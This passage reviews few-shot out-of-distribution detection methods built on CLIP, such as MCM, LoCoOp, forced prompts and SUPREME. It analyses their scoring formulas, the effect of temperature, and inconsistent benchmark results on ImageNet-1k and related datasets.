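*Generalized Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the temperature $T$ as 1. This is very high for cosines, so the probabilities are almost equal, which with 1,000 classes means about 0.001 each. In a plot in *Mitigating the Modality Gap* (Wang, Riddell and colleagues, 2026), MCM scores for known and unknown images range from about 0.00105 to 0.00120.

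These numbers are useless as probabilities but can still rank images well. When the cosines differ by only a few tenths, the logarithm of the score is approximately

$$\log S_{\text{MCM}} \approx \max_k \cos(z,t_k) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \cos(z,t_j) - \log N$$

The score therefore measures how far the best class is ahead of the average class. As in the earlier ODIN example, a lower temperature would put more weight on the classes closest to the best one in score. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 classes. Image A shows a known breed of dog, and a similar breed is also one of the classes.

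| Image | Cosine, best class | Cosine, runner-up | Cosine, other 998 classes | Score, $T = 0.01$ | Score, $T = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, known | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.731 | 0.001150 |
| B, unknown | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.956 | 0.001105 |
| C, unknown | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.731 | 0.001150 |

At a temperature of 0.01, the similar breed lowers A's confidence below B's, so a detector would reject A, the known image, first. At a temperature of 1, the similar breed has little effect, and A scores higher than B.

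The choice of temperature probably explains much of MCM's success. In *FA* (Lu, Lai and colleagues, 2025), MCM averages 90.7% AUROC over the four unknown datasets, while an ordinary version of softmax confidence on CLIP's image encoder averages 74.7%. The lower figure comes from an earlier paper, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of temperature.

CLIP's features also help. Training on captions rewards a network for preserving many more differences between images than training on 64 class labels does, so CLIP should suffer less from supervision collapse. Having many known classes makes the average a steadier reference, but it isn't essential. Li and colleagues found that MCM reached an AUROC of 98.9% with only ten ImageNet classes as the known classes and twenty others as the unknown ones.

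MCM is still shift-invariant, so images A and C get the same score at any temperature, even though every cosine is 0.1 lower for image C. The largest logit does not have this problem, but its average AUROC in the comparison by Lu and colleagues was 88.8%, slightly lower than MCM's. It was better on Textures (88.6% compared with 85.8%) and worse on iNaturalist (88.0% compared with 94.2%). The part of the similarities that all classes share apparently contains useful information for some unknown images and mostly noise for others.

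MCM also performs poorly when unknown images resemble a known class. Its AUROC was 74.1% on NINCO, a carefully cleaned set of unknown images, and 64.4% on SSB-hard, whose classes are close in meaning to those of ImageNet-1k. A cut-off chosen for one list of classes is hard to reuse for another, because the scores shrink as the list grows. They would be about ten times as high with 100 classes as with 1,000.

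### Learned prompts and LoCoOp

The text prototypes depend on the wording of the sentences, and a few labelled images can improve that wording. CoOp, a method for few-shot classification, replaces the words "a photo of a" with learned vectors $V_1, \dots, V_L$ and keeps the class name after them. Gradient descent adjusts these vectors to lower the classification loss while both encoders stay frozen. The detector then applies MCM to the new text prototypes. CoOp's training includes no unknown images, so its loss does not directly improve detection.

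LoCoOp, which Miyai and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds unknown examples inside the labelled photographs. CLIP's image encoder computes features for a grid of 14 × 14 regions as well as for the whole image. Regions with low similarity to the image's class, such as the lawn around a dalmatian, serve as unknown examples. Writing $R$ for these regions and $C$ for the number of classes, the loss for an image of class $y$ is

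$$L = -\log p(y\mid x) - \frac{\alpha}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C}\log p(k\mid r)$$

The second part makes the probabilities for each background region more equal, as outlier exposure does for images from left-out classes. Li and colleagues print this part without its minus sign, which must be a mistake because that version would reward uneven probabilities.

LoCoOp can use MCM as its score or add a local version of it. The combined score, GL-MCM, uses the embedding $z_i$ of each region $i$:

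$$S_{\text{GL}}(x) = S_{\text{MCM}}(x) + \max_{i,k}\frac{e^{\cos(z_i,\,t_k)/T}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(z_i,\,t_j)/T}}$$

The extra term helps when a known object fills only a small part of a photograph. It can also raise the score of an unknown image that has one familiar-looking region.

### Crops as unknown examples

Backgrounds are easy to tell from objects, so they may teach the classifier little about unknown images that resemble a known class. Bai, Han and colleagues (2024), in *ID-like Prompt Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, look for harder examples. They take 256 random crops of each labelled image and measure how similar each crop is to the sentence for the image's class. They use the 32 most similar crops as known examples and the 32 least similar as unknown ones. Even the least similar crops may resemble the known class, because they may include part of the object,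 such as a dalmatian's spotted fur.

The method learns one prompt for each known class and 100 further prompts, without class names, for unknown images. If $s_k$ is the cosine between an image and the prompt for class $k$, and $o_c$ is its cosine with unknown prompt $c$, the score is

$$S_{\text{ID-like}}(x) = \frac{\sum_k e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/T} + \sum_c e^{o_c/T}}$$

This is the total probability of the known classes in a softmax with 100 "none of the above" entries, and it is still shift-invariant. A separate loss reduces the average similarity between the unknown prompts so that they don't converge.

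Bai and colleagues considered two losses for the unknown crops, $-\log(1-q)$ and $\log q$, where $q$ is the crop's score. Both fall as $q$ falls, but they found that $\log q$ made the prompts easier to optimize. The derivatives with respect to the logit of $q$ are $q$ for the first loss and $1-q$ for the second, so for a crop with a score of 0.9, the gradient is 0.9 with $-\log(1-q)$ and only 0.1 with $\log q$. This weaker correction of high scores may be an advantage here, since some of the supposedly unknown crops show the known class.

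### Names for unknown classes in AMCN

AMCN, the method of Fang and colleagues, also learns prompts for unknown classes. Some contain class names from other datasets that are not among the known classes. Others start from such names but also learn the vectors for the names themselves. The training losses pull labelled images towards the prompts for their own class and away from those for unknown classes. One loss is zero only if an image is closer to its class prompt than to the average unknown prompt.

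AMCN has a separate cut-off for each class, because some classes are more varied than others. It compares a class score $S_c$ with a threshold $P_c$:

$$S_c(x) = \frac{e^{o_c(x)}}{\tau_0 + M_c}, \qquad P_c = \lambda\mu_c + (1-\lambda)\sigma_c$$

Here $o_c(x)$ is the logit of class $c$, and $M_c$ is a running estimate of $e^{o_c}$ for images outside the class. $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of $S_c$ over the labelled images of the class, and $\tau_0$ and $\lambda$ are settings. The detector rejects an image if every class excludes it.

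The published rule excludes an image from a class when $S_c$ is *above* the threshold, but a higher logit should mean a better match, so the inequality is probably backwards. If it is reversed, a more varied class gets a higher threshold and becomes harder to enter, when it should be easier. The formula for $\sigma_c$ also divides by the number of examples minus one, which makes it undefined for a single example, so the one-shot version must set its thresholds in some other way.

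On iNaturalist, replacing a fixed threshold with the class-specific ones raised AMCN's AUROC from 93.8% to 96.2% with one example per class.

### Forced prompts

Lu and colleagues use no unknown examples at all. Their method, forced prompt learning, keeps a frozen copy of the sentence "a photo of a dalmatian" and trains a second copy of its opening words. If $s^f_k$ and $s^o_k$ are an image's cosines with the learned and the frozen text for class $k$, the loss is

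$$L = -\log\frac{e^{s^f_y}}{\sum_j e^{s^f_j} + K\sum_j e^{s^o_j}}$$

The temperature is 1 and the weight $K$ is 3. With $K = 0$ the method would be CoOp. The frozen texts act as competitors, so the learned text for the right class has to fit the image better than the original sentence does. The score has the same denominator and puts the best match among all 2,000 texts in the numerator:

$$S_{\text{FA}}(x) = \frac{\max_k\max\bigl(e^{s^f_k},\,e^{s^o_k}\bigr)}{\sum_j e^{s^f_j} + K\sum_j e^{s^o_j}}$$

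The frozen texts partly remove the problem of shift invariance. Suppose training raises a known image's similarity to all 1,000 learned texts by a small amount $\delta$. In MCM, this increase would cancel. Here the image's similarity to the frozen texts stays the same, so the logarithm of the denominator rises by only about $\delta/4$, and the logarithm of the score rises by about $\tfrac34\delta$. The detector can therefore respond to an image's similarity to the learned texts as a group. A shift that changes similarity to the learned and frozen texts equally still cancels.

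The wording of the frozen texts matters a lot. With 16 examples per class, the method's average AUROC fell from 93.8% to 91.3% when the frozen prompt started from random vectors instead of "a photo of a". Training the same prompt with the ordinary classification loss gave 91.0%.

### Text and image prototypes together

CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the embedding space, a separation researchers call the modality gap. An unknown image may therefore be very similar to a text prototype only because it lies on the side of the image region nearest the text embeddings. Wang and colleagues address this by adding image prototypes, the same class averages that a prototypical network uses, because comparing images with images avoids the gap.

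Their method, SUPREME, has three learned parts. Its prompts depend on the query image and on an estimate of how the training images are distributed. It also learns a linear map from image embeddings to the text region and another in the opposite direction. If $z'$ is the mapped embedding of the query, $\mathcal{T}$ the set of text prototypes, $\mathcal{I}$ the set of image prototypes, and $S(a, P)$ the MCM score of an embedding $a$ against the prototypes $P$, the detector's score is

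$$S_{\text{GMP}}(x) = \tfrac14\bigl[S(z,\mathcal{T}) + S(z,\mathcal{I}) + S(z',\mathcal{T}) + S(z',\mathcal{I})\bigr]$$

Image prototypes improve detection even without training. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, averaging the scores from text and image prototypes reduced FPR95 from 32.6% to 24.2%. But the image prototypes were averages over the full training set, so they were much less noisy than prototypes made from a few images. When SUPREME was trained on 16 examples per class of ImageNet-1k, replacing its full score with MCM increased FPR95 from 20.7% to 26.0%.

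### Results on ImageNet-1k

Lu and colleagues reran most of these methods with ViT-B/16. The table gives AUROC, followed by FPR95, each averaged over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures.

| Method | No examples | 1 example per class | 16 examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 90.7% / 42.6% | – | – |
| GL-MCM | 90.9% / 35.0% | – | – |
| CoOp with MCM | – | 90.0% / 44.2% | 91.5% / 37.9% |
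| LoCoOp with MCM | – | 91.6% / 38.9% | 92.5% / 34.5% |
| LoCoOp with GL-MCM | – | 92.2% / 32.5% | 93.1% / 28.9% |
| ID-like prompts | – | 91.9% / 36.4% | 90.5% / 41.2% |
| Forced prompts with MCM | – | 93.3% / 31.4% | 93.8% / 29.1% |
| Forced prompts with GL-MCM | – | 93.3% / 27.8% | 93.8% / 25.7% |

Training CoOp on one example per class gave slightly worse detection than using no examples. The best method improved on MCM's AUROC by 2.6 points with one example per class and 3.1 points with 16, so the other 15,000 labelled images added only half a point. Those images helped classification more, raising the accuracy of forced prompts from 68.7% to 71.0%.

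With one example per class and the MCM score, more than three-quarters of the average AUROC improvement from forced prompts came from one dataset, Textures. The AUROC rose by 8.1 points on Textures, 1.9 on Places and 0.6 on iNaturalist, and fell by 0.2 on SUN.

Some methods improve on MCM without any labelled images of the known classes. CLIPN, trained on a large external dataset to recognize when a description does not fit an image, reached 93.2%. Wang and colleagues list 93.0% for EOE, which uses a language model to name likely unknown classes. Both are about level with the best one-shot method in the table.

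AMCN and SUPREME have the best results, but these come from their own papers. AMCN's AUROC across the four datasets averages 93.4% with one example per class and 95.0% with eight. With 16 examples per class, SUPREME has an average AUROC of 95.0% and an FPR95 of 20.7%. The averages printed in both papers do not match the per-dataset results beside them; SUPREME's printed average AUROC, for example, is 95.4% rather than 95.0%.

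Scores for the same method differ between papers by as much as the leads that the papers report. NegPrompt, another method with prompts for unknown classes, has a 16-shot AUROC of 94.8% in Wang and colleagues' table and 90.6% in Lu and colleagues' table. Bai and colleagues' published one-shot results for ID-like prompts average 93.5%, compared with 91.9% in the rerun. Such figures are too inconsistent to rank the best methods reliably, although most of these methods beat zero-shot MCM on this benchmark.

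### Known classes among the unknown images

Bai and colleagues inspected 400 random images from SUN after their method did badly on it. They judged that 145 of them (36%) showed ImageNet-1k classes, such as a tractor, hay or an ocean liner, although the benchmark counts all of these images as unknown.

Suppose a detector recognized every one of these objects, scored the 36% of images containing them like other known images, and rejected all the truly unknown ones. It would accept 95% of that 36%, so its FPR95 would be about 34%. Its AUROC would be about 82%, because those images would score higher than known ones half the time. SUPREME has an FPR95 of 15.9% and an AUROC of 96.1% on SUN. If the sample is typical, SUPREME must be rejecting many images that contain a known object, which improves its scores on the benchmark. A detector can give such images low scores because the object is only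 one part of a scene.

Lu and colleagues therefore also tested on three cleaner sets: OpenImage-O, NINCO and ImageNet-O. With 16 examples per class, forced prompts with MCM averaged 84.1% AUROC, about 10 points lower than on the usual four sets. CoOp and LoCoOp both averaged 82.1%, and ID-like prompts averaged 74.9%. Forced prompts beat CoOp by almost 5 points on NINCO, but both scored about 92% on OpenImage-O. Even the best detector accepted 53.6% of the unknown images in these sets (FPR95).

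### Tuned models on unfamiliar unknowns

Prompt learning can also make a model worse at detecting unknown images that its training did not prepare it for. Li and colleagues tested this by comparing LoCoOp, apparently trained on one example per class, with the zero-shot model it starts from. The table gives AUROCs, with their own method, GOOD, in the last column.

| Known classes | Unknown images | MCM | LoCoOp | GOOD |
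|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ImageNet classes | 20 other ImageNet classes | 98.9% | 92.8% | 98.6% |
| 20 ImageNet classes | 10 other ImageNet classes | 97.7% | 92.3% | 97.7% |
| ImageNet-1k | SSB-hard | 64.4% | 63.2% | 64.4% |
| ImageNet-1k | NINCO | 74.1% | 69.2% | 74.1% |
| ImageNet-1k | OpenImage-O | 91.8% | 90.7% | 91.8% |

LoCoOp was worse than MCM in all five tests, although it beats MCM on the usual benchmark. Li and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. They prove an upper bound on a detector's error that grows with the difference between the tuned model's predictions and those of a general model. Their method therefore adds a penalty for moving the outputs away from those of zero-shot CLIP:

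$$L_{\text{reg}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_k \bigl|f_k - f_k^{\text{CLIP}}\bigr|$$

The penalty has more weight for images that zero-shot CLIP classifies confidently. It removed almost all of the damage, but GOOD did no better than MCM on any of the five tests. GOOD's training with labelled images did not help on unfamiliar unknowns.

The large drops in the rows for 10 and 20 classes may depend on how LoCoOp was trained. When Wang and colleagues reran it on those sets, its AUROCs were 98.5% and 98.9%, about the same as MCM's. The evidence of damage is stronger on NINCO, since the 16-shot LoCoOp of Lu and colleagues also scored below 74.1% there, at 72.8%.

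SUPREME scored 76.0% on a benchmark with similar unknown images, compared with 65.0% for LoCoOp and 59.0% for MCM. MCM's score is surprisingly low, however, and the improvement may be smaller against a stronger run of this baseline.

### Full and partial fine-tuning

Prompt learning changes only a few thousand numbers and leaves the encoders alone. Dong, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested how much this restraint matters. They did not use CLIP. Their model was a vision transformer that had learned from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection of labelled images, and they compared four ways to adapt it:

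- **Full fine-tuning** updates every weight in the network.
- **Linear probing** freezes the network and trains only the final layer.
- **Adapters** are small trainable modules inside the frozen network.
- **Visual prompts** are trainable vectors that the frozen network processes along with the image.

The table gives the AUROC of softmax confidence on ImageNet-1k, averaged over the usual four unknown datasets.

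| Examples per class | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | Adapters | Visual prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.4% | 86.8% | 85.3% | 86.7% |
| 4 | 79.3% | 88.5% | 89.1% | 88.2% |
| 16 | 84.7% | 89.0% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| All | 85.7% | 90.2% | 88.0% | 89.1% |

With two examples per class, full fine-tuning was 13 to 14 points behind the other methods, and its accuracy was also lower, at 54.9% compared with 64% to 68%. Dong and colleagues suggest that full fine-tuning overwrites general knowledge the network needs to recognize unknown images. In support of this, a nearest-neighbour detector reached about 86% on the network before fine-tuning, but 76.0% after full fine-tuning on two examples per class.

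One attempt to restore information lost in fine-tuning joined the original network's features to those of the tuned network and trained a new final layer on both. For full fine-tuning with two examples, this raised the average AUROC of six detectors from 73.6% to 81.1%. Linear probing, which leaves the original network unchanged, did better, averaging 87.1% on the same six detectors without this step.

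No detector was best in every setting. With 16 examples, energy beat softmax confidence by about 2 points for three of the four tuning methods and by half a point for visual prompts. After full fine-tuning on two examples, softmax confidence beat energy by 3 points.

These are again mostly far unknowns. Dong and colleagues also used CIFAR-100 as the known dataset and Tiny ImageNet as the unknown one. Both contain small photographs of everyday things. With two examples per class, no combination of detector and tuning method exceeded 77.5%.

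### Whether the unknown classes are new to CLIP

The benchmarks count an image as unknown if it belongs to none of the known classes, whether or not CLIP was trained on similar images. An iNaturalist plant, for example, is unknown because it isn't in any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. CLIP was trained on captioned images from the web, which probably included many plants, animals, scenes and textures like those in the unknown datasets. OpenAI has not published the training data, so outsiders cannot check this directly.

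Earlier exposure to unknown classes could make them easier to reject. If captions taught CLIP to tell malamutes from dalmatians, the two breeds will have separate embeddings even when the user lists only dalmatians. Earlier exposure helps with the known classes too. The transformer of Dong and colleagues is an even clearer case. It was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which includes the ImageNet-1k classes, so it had already learned most of what its "few-shot" examples were meant to teach.

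This is not a flaw if a user only wants to detect images outside a list of classes, which Kvinge and colleagues call out-of-support detection. But CLIP may embed photographs of an undescribed species or a new industrial defect almost anywhere, and high AUROCs on familiar plants and scenes are little evidence of where. A direct test would need to use unknown classes that first appeared after CLIP was trained, or compare classes that were common in its training captions with classes that were rare.

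A test on satellite images gives some idea of what happens when the *known* classes are unfamiliar. Lu and colleagues used EuroSAT, a set of small satellite pictures of land such as forest and pasture, with the usual four datasets as the unknown images. With 16 examples per class, CoOp with MCM had an average AUROC of 48.3%, slightly worse than guessing, and 32.0% on iNaturalist. The ordinary plant photographs in iNaturalist probably matched a text about forest or pasture better than the satellite pictures did. Forced prompts had an average AUROC of 90.6%, but they accepted 85% of the iNaturalist images as known at the cut-off that kept 95% of the satellite pictures.
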